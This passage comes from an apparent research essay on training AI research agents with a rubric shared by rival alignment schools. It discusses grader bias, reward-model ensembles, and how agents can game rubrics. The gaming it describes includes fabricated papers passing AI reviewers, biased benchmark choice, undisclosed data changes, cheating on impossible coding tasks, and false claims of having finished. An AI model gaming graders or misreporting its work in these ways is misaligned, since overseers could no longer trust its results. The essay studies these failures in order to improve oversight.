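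A reader of the LessWrong post about Baig and colleagues' work fairly objected that the raters had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, and that the best model wrote little and couldn't search the web. Researchers who spent weeks on a shared rubric might agree more than these ten raters did. But the grader would have to apply that rubric to thousands of attempts, probably without spending much more than ten minutes on each.

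Language models did worse than the researchers. Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, and every other model's score could have come from guessing. The test was small, so each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so schools can't assume that a capable model will grade well.

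Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the poor results. Swapping the order of the proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question they were written for, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on 18 such pairs rose by 17 points. A grader with the same bias might reward an alignment paper for echoing the rubric.

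The results for *InsightPro* look much better. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, about the same as the experts had with one another. This may be because *InsightPro* drew its ideas from six systems, so the ideas may have varied widely in quality, whereas all the TASTE proposals came from one system. A group of training attempts would resemble TASTE more closely, because a single agent writes all of them. GPT-6 Astra also agreed with the experts on soundness less than they agreed with one another, and the schools would care about soundness more than most things.

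### Are several judges better than one?

If one judge is unreliable, the schools could use several. Researchers have studied this with reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers use a reward model's scores to train a language model, which can learn to exploit errors in those scores. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained five much smaller ones to imitate its preferences. The five learned from the same data, but with different random starting points and in a different order. In some runs, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the examples, roughly the rate at which human raters disagree. They compared three ways of combining scores $r_1, \ldots, r_k$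 from $k$ reward models:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_i r_i \qquad \text{uncertainty-weighted} = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

The mean can be gamed if even one reward model overrates bad answers. The worst-case rule should prevent this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate them. The uncertainty-weighted rule lowers the reward when the models disagree, and $\lambda$ sets by how much.

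In one test, the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers to each question. With mislabelled data, picking by the mean eventually produced worse answers according to the large model, but the other two rules avoided this. In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced the decline, but stopping it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably limited how much the language model improved.

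Later results are less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles worked better when their members had separate initial training than when they differed only in the final stage. Even separate initial training did not prevent all gaming, because every member made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. Adding members cancels out their independent errors, but if they share a bias, training pushes the language model towards it.

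If rival schools merge their criteria into one list and give it to one language-model grader, that grader's mistakes can affect every criterion. The schools could make a good ensemble, since their members read different papers and worry about different harms. To get that benefit, they would have to keep their scores separate and preferably use different graders.

Treating schools like reward models has another problem. Coste and colleagues' five models all estimated the same thing, so disagreement was a sign that one was wrong. Schools may disagree because they want different things. The uncertainty-weighted rule would lower the reward for a paper that one school considered excellent and the other useless, even if both had judged it correctly by their own standards.

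### Combining the criteria

The choice of rule makes a large difference in the example rubric. Suppose an agent submits three papers:

- Paper P meets all eight shared criteria and neither crux criterion.
- Paper Q meets five shared criteria and both crux criteria.
- Paper R meets all eight shared criteria and one crux criterion.

For the last two rows of the table below, each school calculates its own score, giving half the weight to the eight shared criteria and half to its own crux criterion.

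| Rule | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Mean, crux criteria count double | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Equal weights, but 0 unless both crux criteria are met | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Lower of the two schools' scores | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the schools' scores, minus half their variance | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

With equal weights, P scores higher than Q, so the agent can gain more by polishing its papers than by running the experiments the schools care about most. The schools could give the crux criteria more weight, much as Cogitate weighted its predictions by how central they were to each theory. Q scores higher than P once each crux criterion has more than 1.5 times the weight of a shared criterion. But R, which leaves out one school's experiment, still scores at least as high as Q until each crux criterion has more than three times the weight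 of a shared one.

Requiring both crux criteria solves this problem but makes learning much harder. Suppose that early in training the agent meets each crux criterion in 10% of attempts, independently. Only 1% of attempts then meet both. If training compares eight attempts at a time, as it did for Meta's research planner, about 92% of groups will contain no attempt that meets both. Every paper in those groups, even one like R, scores 0, the same as a blank page, so the agent learns nothing from them.

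The rule also gives each school a veto over papers its criterion doesn't apply to, such as a study of a model that has no users. The schools could exempt those papers from the criterion, but then the agent might learn to choose topics that let it avoid difficult experiments.

Using the lower of the two schools' scores is less strict. P still gets 0.50, so the agent can learn from improvements in form, but R gets no credit for its first crux experiment without the second. The uncertainty-weighted rule gives R partial credit and still ranks Q first, which seems closest to what the schools would want here. They would also have to agree on the size of the penalty, as well as the criteria.

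Some evidence suggests that stricter rules help. In the medical study that gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group, training recovered about a third of the quality lost under ordinary scoring. The groups came from a single rubric, so the study doesn't show how well the rule would work when each criterion comes from a different school.

### If the grader makes the same mistake on both crux criteria

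Requiring a paper to meet both crux criteria protects the schools only if the grader can tell whether it does. Suppose, for illustration, that the grader wrongly passes 10% of worthless papers on each criterion, and the agent submits 100 worthless papers. If each has a probability $p$ of wrongly passing both criteria, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-p)^{100}$.

| How the grader's mistakes are related | Passes both criteria in one attempt | Passes both at least once in 100 attempts |
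|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 63% |
| Half of the mistakes on one criterion coincide with mistakes on the other | 5% | 99.4% |
| Always coincide | 10% | More than 99.99% |

So a second crux criterion adds much less protection when the grader can be fooled in the same way on both. This seems likely if one language model grades the whole rubric. A model that accepts a discussion of deceptive abilities as a test of them would probably make the same mistake with harm to users. Using different graders might help, but the weak and strong graders that Mahmoud and colleagues studied made the same types of mistake in nearly the same proportions.

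Even if the mistakes were independent, that would only delay the problem. The chance of at least one false pass is over 99% after 500 attempts, and training can involve many thousands.

The strict rule also makes each false pass more damaging. If a worthless paper meets all eight shared criteria and the grader wrongly passes it on both crux criteria, its score rises from 0 to 1. If all ten criteria had equal weight, it would rise only from 0.8 to 1. The other papers in its group may all have scored 0, so training would push the agent strongly towards whatever distinguished this one. That would do little lasting harm if the grader had been careless, but if the paper's wording had misled it, the agent could learn to reuse that wording.

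### Separate reviewers for each school

Jha and colleagues instead recommend that researchers state what they are trying to align and with what, and that major conferences have separate submission tracks and reviewer pools for different areas of alignment. They point to Roytburg and Miller's finding that the safety and ethics communities mostly cite their own work, and argue that separate pools would probably match real areas of expertise. Baig and colleagues independently make a similar suggestion for collecting ratings. They would have researchers judge work in their own narrower areas, because so many disagreements came from different expectations about how techniques would work.

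This proposal concerns human reviewers, and Jha and colleagues don't discuss using the reviews to train an agent. They are also cautious about the proposal, because their three ideals aren't the only possible ones and separate tracks could make the divisions seem more permanent than they are.

If training used separate pools, each school could keep its own rubric and devote most of its criteria to substance. Neither school would have to give up its crux experiment to get the other's agreement. A low score would also be easier to interpret, because it would mean the work had failed by one school's standards rather than by a combination of two.

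The drawback is that nobody has to consider the other school's objections. An agent trained only on a social-judiciousness rubric could get full marks for a method that reduces hallucination without checking whether the method also makes a model better at deceiving its overseers. If the takeover-avoidance school is right about that risk, the agent would produce more of the work that school most wants to prevent, and a second agent trained by that school wouldn't undo this.

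Each school could instead keep its own rubric but let the other attack it before training, using a procedure like Yang and colleagues'. The schools could then report both scores for every paper, including papers by agents trained on only one rubric. This would keep most of the benefit of an opponent's search for loopholes, and the schools would need to agree only on how the attacks work. They would still need a rule for combining the scores if they wanted to train a single agent on both.

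## When does research meet every criterion and inform no one?

Whichever rule the schools use to combine their scores, a paper can earn full marks without changing either school's beliefs. This can happen without cheating, because a criterion can require a test without ensuring that the result depends on who is right. The experimental evidence comes from automated research and automated peer review, where rival schools did not negotiate the criteria and nobody trained the agents on the reviewers' scores. This evidence can therefore show what work a grader will pass, but not how often a trained agent would produce it.

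### How much an experiment can tell the schools

In a paper on a method for reducing hallucination, a research agent could try to meet criterion 9 of the example rubric, the test of deceptive abilities, with either of these:

- **A deception test.** The model fails a task and then tries to convince an overseer that it succeeded. The result is positive if the model gets away with this more often after the training than before.
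- **A quiz.** The model answers factual questions about how people deceive one another. The result is positive if its score rises.

Suppose the takeover-avoidance school thinks the method makes models better at deception, and its rivals think it doesn't. The deception test comes out positive with probability 0.9 if the school is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. The probabilities for the quiz are 0.9 and 0.88, because any model that gets its facts right more often should do better on the quiz.

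Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is measurable in bits. If the probability of "yes" is $p$, the uncertainty is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. An experiment's expected information is the average amount by which its result reduces uncertainty about which side is right. If the two sides start at even odds, and a positive result has probability $p_1$ if the school is right and $p_2$ if it is wrong, the expected information is

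$$I = h\left(\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\right) - \frac{h(p_1)+h(p_2)}{2}$$

| | Deception test | Quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the school is right, after a positive result | 82% | 50.6% |
| Chance that the school is right, after a negative result | 11% | 45% |
| Expected information | 0.40 bits | 0.0007 bits |

Even 500 independent repeats of the quiz would be less informative than one run of the deception test. Yet both experiments could have the same sample size, ablations, error bars and released code, and a lenient grader would pass both on criterion 9.

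A criterion requiring statistical power wouldn't separate them either. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) uses "leverage" as a rough measure of how demanding a test is. Leverage is the chance of a significant result when an effect is real, divided by the chance when it isn't. If the quiz had a 5% chance of a positive result when the method does nothing, its leverage would be 0.9/0.05, or 18, which is excellent. But neither school believes the method does nothing, and the ratio between the views they do hold is 0.9/0.88, or 1.02.

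An experiment like this may still be worth running. A hospital would want to know whether its chatbot makes fewer mistakes, even if both schools expect it to.

### Severe testing

Philosophers of science have a related idea, which Karl Popper called severity. According to Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and the hypothesis would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. If the takeover-avoidance school is wrong, its prediction fails the deception test 80% of the time but the quiz only 12% of the time. Passing the quiz is therefore poor evidence for the school's view, however carefully the agent ran it.

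Mayo also explains why a large shift in the odds between two hypotheses can be misleading. One reason is selective reporting. Suppose the agent runs the deception test 20 times independently and reports a single positive run. A reader who thinks it was the only run would multiply the odds in the school's favour by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. But even if the school is wrong, 20 runs produce at least one positive result 98.8% of the time, so the odds should move by only about 1%. The reader can't do the correct calculation because the paper omits the other 19 runs.

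AI systems do select results in this way. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers about them. They reversed the test results of five candidate projects, so that the project with the best training results had the worst test results. The part of each system that chooses what to report favoured strong test results even when the other results were weak. A grader that reads only the paper can't judge severity in Mayo's sense. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) points out that this requires an audit of the whole testing process, including the parts that nobody reported.

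The other reason is that both hypotheses may be wrong. Mayo discusses a dispute between someone who thinks all swans are black and someone who thinks 90% are white. If 30% of the swans in a sample are white, the data rule out the first claim and favour the second, but the second is still a bad description of swans. Two alignment schools could have the same problem. If one predicts a large rise in deceptive ability and the other predicts no change, a large fall might favour the second while giving both good reason to reconsider.

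### What such work could look like

Uninformative work could satisfy the example rubric in several ways. Some have already happened, while others are inferences about what a trained agent might do.

| Kind of work | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both schools expect the same result | The quiz, offered as a test of deceptive abilities | Observed among human scientists, inferred for agents |
| Each school can read the result as support | A "modest" change in deceptive ability, with no agreement on what size would matter | Observed among human scientists, inferred for agents |
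| The outcome is fairly predictable beforehand | A trial of the method on problems that earlier methods had nearly solved | Partly observed in agents |
| The text mentions work that the agent didn't do | A table of ablations that nobody ran | Observed in agents |

The human examples come from Cogitate, where the two theories made the same prediction about the classifier and both camps later found support in the same data. An agent could drift towards such work without intending to, because a safe question scores as well under the rubric as a contested one.

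Luo and colleagues found that The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy problems. They invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, and made 20 benchmarks at five levels of difficulty. The system had to choose four benchmarks for testing its own method. When it could see the best previous score on each, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't. It tended to choose problems where there was less left to learn, though this doesn't prove that it was trying to avoid a difficult test. Agent Laboratory didn't favour easy benchmarks, and took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice.

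Both systems also sometimes used only part of the data, or made up a new dataset, without disclosing this in their papers. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had trained on the test data. These systems used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

Training can encourage a model to mention work without doing it. Medical rubrics gave credit to answers that named relevant items without analysing them, and Arcadia's essay-writing agents mostly reworded their posts instead of adding evidence.

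### Papers with no experiments behind them

A paper reporting an experiment that never took place is the extreme case. Its made-up result is equally likely whichever school is right, so it carries no information about which one is.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested whether language models would accept such papers. GPT-5 proposed topics in AI research, invented the data, drew the figures and wrote the papers. To make each paper persuasive, it used one of five techniques or all five together. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed each paper using a rubric, and the researchers averaged their overall scores.

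The researchers had the same three models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, to decide which scores counted as acceptance. They chose the stricter threshold, a score of 7, to match the conference's acceptance rate of 31.7%. They estimated that a real submission scoring 6.67, the looser threshold, had at least an even chance of acceptance by the conference.

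| Technique | Accepted, stricter threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | At least one reviewer questioned the paper's integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim very large improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Compare only with weak alternatives | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Add impressive-looking statistics and ablations | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polish the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Include a proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
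| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

By this measure, the invented papers did at least as well as real submissions whichever technique GPT-5 used. The result for statistics and ablations is the most worrying for the example rubric, because criteria 4 and 5 require them.

The reviewers often flagged integrity problems but still gave good scores. Depending on the technique, o3 gave acceptance-level scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged. When Jiang and colleagues told the reviewers to check explicitly for fabrication, the share of papers flagged rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, but the share accepted at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28.0% to 44.0%. o3 correctly distinguished real papers from invented ones 67% of the time, and the other two models did no better than guessing.

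These reviewers had only the paper to go on, and better models are now available. But GPT-5 received no feedback from the reviewers, whereas an agent in training would receive thousands of scores and could learn which inventions worked. In a later study, *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026), rewording only the abstract raised AI reviewers' ratings for most papers.

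AI agents can also write unsound papers when no one has told them to deceive. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of the original AI Scientist in which coding errors ruined five of twelve experiments. Four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

Liu and colleagues also use game theory to show how careless reviewing and unhelpful research could sustain each other. Let $x$ be the share of researchers who aim mainly at acceptance rather than discovery, and $y$ the share of reviews that rely on superficial signs of quality. Then

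$$\text{researcher's gain from aiming at acceptance} = \alpha + \beta y$$
$$\text{reviewer's gain from a superficial review} = \gamma + \kappa x$$

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are negative, so that exploration and careful review are the better choices when everyone else explores and reviews carefully. If $\beta$ and $\kappa$ are large enough, both gains become positive once superficial practices are common. The community then has two stable states, and it can stay in the worse one because nobody benefits from changing alone. With $\alpha=-1$ and $\beta=2$, for example, aiming at acceptance is the better choice once more than half of reviews are superficial.

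This model is theoretical and its numbers are illustrative, so it can't predict what any real community will do. A shared rubric's grader also doesn't choose how hard to work, but the schools choose how much of the agent's research to read. They will be more tempted to trust the scores as the number of papers grows.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Even schools that read every paper might not catch the worst mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on approval concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to find them:

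1. On some research tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong, so reviewers approve certain errors.
2. Training on their approval discourages the errors they catch, but not the errors they miss.
3. The errors that survive training are therefore mostly ones that reviewers will miss again.
4. In many sciences, later work exposes such errors. In alignment, people might discover the mistake only after they have deployed a dangerous model.

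The third step doesn't mean the research gets worse overall. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would miss 20, and training eliminates 72 of the other 80. The share that reviewers miss would rise from 20% to 71% (20 of the remaining 28), but the agent would be far more reliable. The total number of errors would rise only if training also added errors that reviewers miss, perhaps by rewarding confident conclusions.

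Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine many papers into one judgement of whether a model is safe. If ten independent papers each doubled the odds that the model was safe, they would multiply the odds by 1,024. If all ten relied on the same assumption, they might raise the odds little more than one paper would. An agent whose papers are scored separately could therefore keep earning full marks for papers that add almost no evidence.

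People did catch the errors in many cases. Wen and colleagues found four ways their agents had gamed the score. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel rejected most of the new credit that a weak grader gave late in training. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time.

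The panel's findings support the argument but also limit it, because better graders could see what the training grader had missed. Errors may therefore be concentrated where whoever supplies the reward tends to miss them, but reviewers with different weaknesses could still find them.

Checking a paper against its references, logs and code also helps. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) analysed 100 AI-fabricated citations from 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, another leading AI conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper and missed them, although looking up the references would have exposed them. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in AI-written research. It was right 51% of the time, or about chance, when given only the paper, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

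Nobody can use code or a library catalogue to check whether a result from today's models will apply to a much more capable one. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about this kind of judgement. The errors people have caught can't show how common mistakes in these judgements are, because nobody knows how many have been missed.

### Correct answers without understanding

Computers can check mathematical proofs, so mathematicians can be much surer than alignment researchers that a result is correct. Some still worry that they could learn nothing from correct results. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

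More than 7,000 people signed the statement within about a week. Its reasoning resembles Goodhart's law. Solving a famous math problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify those ideas until they were clear enough for a textbook. AI companies now treat the problems as benchmarks and often announce solutions before anyone has done this work.

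A proof that settles an open question gives mathematicians a great deal of information, in the sense of bits, about which side was right. The medallists' complaint is that they also want to understand why the answer is true and what else the ideas can explain.

Other mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) replies that some mathematicians value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, while others solve problems mainly to gain understanding. Gowers doesn't want to call either attitude wrong. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians may need to work together to interpret what an AI system produces, as they already do with some human proofs.

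Alignment schools could have the same disagreement, with one wanting methods that work and another wanting explanations. Explanations have a practical use here, because researchers need to judge whether a method will still work on stronger models, and knowing why it works on current ones should help. None of the ten criteria in the example rubric requires an explanation of why a method works.

### Would a criterion for informativeness help?

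The schools could add a criterion that their predictions for the main experiment must differ substantially. If the agent supplied the predictions, it could meet this criterion by exaggerating the disagreement. If it reported the schools' probabilities for the quiz as 0.9 and 0.2, instead of 0.9 and 0.88, the quiz would appear to provide 0.40 bits of information instead of 0.0007.

To catch such research, the grader would need accurate information about what each school expects. It might also be a poor judge of what is worth finding out. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human selectors favoured proposals that people had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o did not.

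It would be safer for the schools to make the predictions themselves:

1. The agent submits a design that specifies what would count as a positive result.
2. Each school states how probable it thinks a positive result is, without seeing the other's answer.
3. A program calculates the expected information. The design meets the criterion if this exceeds a threshold that the schools agreed in advance, such as 0.1 bits.
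4. The agent runs the experiment and reports every run.

The deception test would pass and the quiz would fail. The agent would have no reason to prefer one outcome, because it would earn the credit before there was a result. Someone would still have to check the logs to confirm that the agent hadn't already run the experiment in private and submitted only the designs that worked. The schools should also say which results would surprise them both, in case neither is right.

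A school could still block an experiment it feared by giving the same probability as its rival, which would reduce the expected information to zero. Scoring the schools' forecasts would penalize this. Under a logarithmic rule, a school that gave probability $q$ to what actually happened loses $-\log_2 q$ points. If it believes that a positive result has probability 0.2 and says so, it expects to lose 0.72 points. If it says 0.88 to match its rival, it expects to lose 2.48. Scoring would discourage dishonest forecasts only if the school cared about its record more than it feared the experiment.

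The main difficulty is scale, since people can't make forecasts for thousands of training attempts. The schools could forecast a random sample, which would leave most attempts without this part of the reward. They could also train models to predict their answers, but then the agent would have another grader to game.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest a different way to reward information. An agent would condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and its score would depend on how well a separate agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. The score wouldn't rely on anyone's claims about how informative the papers were. But if the original conclusions were wrong, papers that reproduced the mistakes would score well.

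## Can the criteria be changed after gaming is found without undoing the agreement?

Suppose the schools discover that an agent has been meeting criterion 9 with quizzes about deception, from which they learn almost nothing. They would want to tighten the wording, but each school signed the agreement partly because the other couldn't change the criteria after seeing results, and an amendment would be such a change. An agent that keeps optimising can exploit any flaw the schools leave in the rubric, but if they can amend it whenever they like, it no longer binds anyone.

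The hard case is a school that calls a result gaming because it dislikes the result. Suppose the takeover-avoidance school promised to drop its objection to the agent's hallucination method if a deception test found no increase in deceptive ability. The agent runs a good test and finds no increase. The school could still break its promise by claiming that the agent exploited loose wording and didn't run a real test. The social-judiciousness school would be right to make the same complaint about the quizzes, which nearly always show an increase.

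Nobody appears to have amended a shared rubric while training an agent on it. The closest evidence comes from theories about promises and contracts, human scientists who depart from their registered plans, and a conference that changed its rules because of AI. This evidence is mainly relevant to how the schools would treat each other, and has little bearing on how an agent would respond to a change.

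### Why the power to revise weakens a promise

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by sticking to a rule. This holds even if everyone agrees on the goal and the government knows exactly what its actions will do. One of its examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. If people were sure the government would never build levees there, they would stay away. But they expect the government to protect any houses there, so they build them and the government builds the levees.

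The argument needs only two periods. The government chooses policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, people make decisions $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $S$ measures how good the outcome is for everyone. People choose $x_1$ with an eye to the policy they expect later, so it depends on both policies: $x_1 = X_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Their later decision is $x_2 = X_2(x_1, \pi_1, \pi_2)$. The best second-period policy satisfies

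$$\underbrace{\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}}_{\text{effects from period 2 onwards}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]}_{\text{effects through earlier decisions}}=0$$

By the second period, people have already chosen $x_1$. A government that is free to choose again will ignore the second part and set only the first part to zero. This gives a worse result unless the second part is zero, for instance because people's earlier decisions don't depend on what they expect the government to do ($\partial X_1/\partial \pi_2 = 0$).

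In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts to the rewards it has received, so the possibility of a later change to the rubric doesn't affect its behavior. The schools, however, do look ahead. If a school expects to renegotiate criterion 9, it has less reason to check the wording now, and its rival has less reason to commit to an interpretation of the results that could hurt its own position. An amendment procedure therefore mainly has to protect what the schools expect of each other.

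The schools are also in a worse position than Kydland and Prescott's government. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result is surprising because it holds even in a society of identical households with the same tastes. Rival schools want different things, so they also have the ordinary reasons to distrust each other.

Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They also recommend institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies, and suggest that Congress could pass changes that take effect only after two years. A delay would make it harder for a school to aim an amendment at a particular result. But their advice to keep policies constant until economists understand the economy better would be bad for a rubric, because an agent can keep finding ways to game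 it throughout training.

### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what happens in every possible situation, but people can rarely write one because they can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify every relevant fact. Reward designers have the same trouble. An AI system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to circle round the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

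People sometimes leave gaps in an agreement on purpose because they expect to know more later. They may plan to renegotiate, or to have a third party such as a court fill the gaps. Shared rubrics would probably need both. People may also keep quiet about a gap because mentioning it would give away an advantage. This limits the benefit of having rival schools check a rubric for loopholes, since a school will look hard for loopholes that help its rival but has no incentive to report one that helps itself.

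Somebody has to decide what happens when a contract doesn't cover a situation. A standard result in economics is that this authority should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect what the two parties produce together. In rubric training, that might well be the developer, who chooses the grader and decides when to stop training. The schools would have good reason to object if the developer's own researchers belonged to one of those schools.

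Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on the finding that a contract's original terms set the starting point for bargaining over any new ones. What happens if talks about an amendment fail is therefore one of the most important things for the schools to settle at the start. Each obvious answer gives somebody a reason to let the talks fail:

| If the schools can't agree | Who may gain by stalling |
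|---|---|
| The old rubric stays in force | The school that the loophole helps |
| Training stops | A school that would prefer the agent to do no research |
| The schools drop the disputed criterion | The school that never wanted it |
| A neutral party decides | The school that expects to persuade that party |

With the quizzes, the takeover-avoidance school could gain from keeping the old wording, because the agent would go on producing papers that seem to confirm that school's fears. It could refuse to close the loophole unless the other school gave up something in return.

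One weakness of the comparison with contracts is that human contracts work because people share many unwritten norms. If someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room and a vase appears in the way, the worker will walk around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will need some way of consulting such norms. Rival schools couldn't simply point an agent or an arbitrator to the norms of alignment research, because much of their disagreement is about those norms.

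The other weakness is more encouraging, because the schools can change an agent's reward without its consent, while an employer needs an employee's consent to a new contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss more advanced systems that might resist such changes or withhold information to preserve their original reward, but they describe this part of their analysis as speculative.

### Precise criteria or general ones

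The schools could try to avoid amendments by writing criteria general enough to cover gaming that nobody has thought of. Lawmakers have a similar choice between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a ban on careless driving. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing: lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, and a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write than standards but less to apply.

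Precise rules are likely to be better than general requirements for a rubric that a grader will apply thousands of times. Suppose the schools need an extra 200 hours to agree on exactly what counts as a test of deceptive abilities, while judging each paper against a general requirement takes an expert an extra half hour. The precise rule saves time overall if there are more than 400 papers.

Precise criteria draw the line in the wrong place for some papers. If criterion 9 required at least 200 scenarios in which a model tries to mislead an overseer, an excellent study with 150 would fail and a careless one with 200 would pass. An agent can learn to produce the careless one. Kaplow notes that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. This is usually an advantage when the law is good, but precise criteria also let a research agent learn what it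 can leave out without losing credit.

A general criterion, such as "the test would have detected a meaningful increase in deceptive ability", leaves fewer loopholes. But somebody has to decide what it means after seeing the paper, which brings back the hard case. The schools could train the agent on the precise version and have experts apply the general version to a small sample of papers. If the two versions began to give different results, that would suggest the precise one needed amending.

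### What scientists do with their registered plans

Human scientists who preregister a study promise to follow a plan, but usually nobody stops them from changing it. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined all 23 articles that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. They set aside 11 of the articles' 38 plans because it was unclear which document was the final plan, or because the plan lacked basic details.

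Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that they didn't fully disclose. These were the three parts of the plan that the studies changed most often:

| Part of the plan | Studies that disclosed all changes | Studies that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 6 | 5 |
| Rules for excluding data | 5 | 12 |
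| Statistical analysis | 5 | 13 |

Many departures were trivial or sensible. One team planned to test 80 children and accidentally tested 81. Scientists also find mistakes in their plans, or discover that the data don't suit the analysis they had chosen. Claesen and colleagues changed their own checklist too, dropping two of its eight items because they couldn't interpret them consistently. They disclosed the change. They also sent their assessments to the original scientists, and corrected some after reading the replies.

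Twenty-seven early studies from one journal are a small sample, and the journal didn't review the plans. But *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) found similar problems in 300 psychology studies. Plans often lacked methodological details, and researchers often departed from them without saying so. The paper recommends better templates and training, and more open reporting of changes.

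It seems to matter whether anyone else checks the plan. If plans stopped scientists from hunting for positive results, preregistered studies should have a smaller share of them. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others and found no such difference. It cites an earlier comparison in which 44% of registered reports had positive results, against 96% of ordinary papers. Reviewers check the plans for registered reports in advance, which may explain part of the gap, though scientists may also choose riskier hypotheses for them. Two other comparisons, which counted registered reports together with other preregistered studies, found smaller gaps of 15 and 18 percentage points.

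Schools using a shared rubric would have an advantage over these psychologists because a developer can automatically record every version of the criteria, the weights, the grader and its instructions. Nobody would have to search an article for undisclosed changes. But the records would show only that the rubric had changed, and the schools would still have to judge whether the reason was good.

### Changing a plan without knowing whom it helps

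A late change is more trustworthy if the people making it don't know how it will affect the results. In many clinical trials, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is receiving the drug until the end. If the investigators amend the protocol before they know this, they can't easily pick a change that makes the drug look good. This protection is incomplete, because side effects can reveal who is receiving the drug. Registering a trial is not enough either. Claesen and colleagues note that the outcomes reported in trials often differ from the ones registered.

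Other researchers can do the same with scrambled or disguised data. *Are Semantic Representations Stable?* (2026) is a study of what people mean by quantifiers such as "most" and "more than half". Its researchers registered their analysis plan, checked and adjusted it using a blinded version of the data, and posted the final plan before analysing the real data. Cogitate similarly adjusted its analyses using data it had set aside for tuning, and registered the changes.

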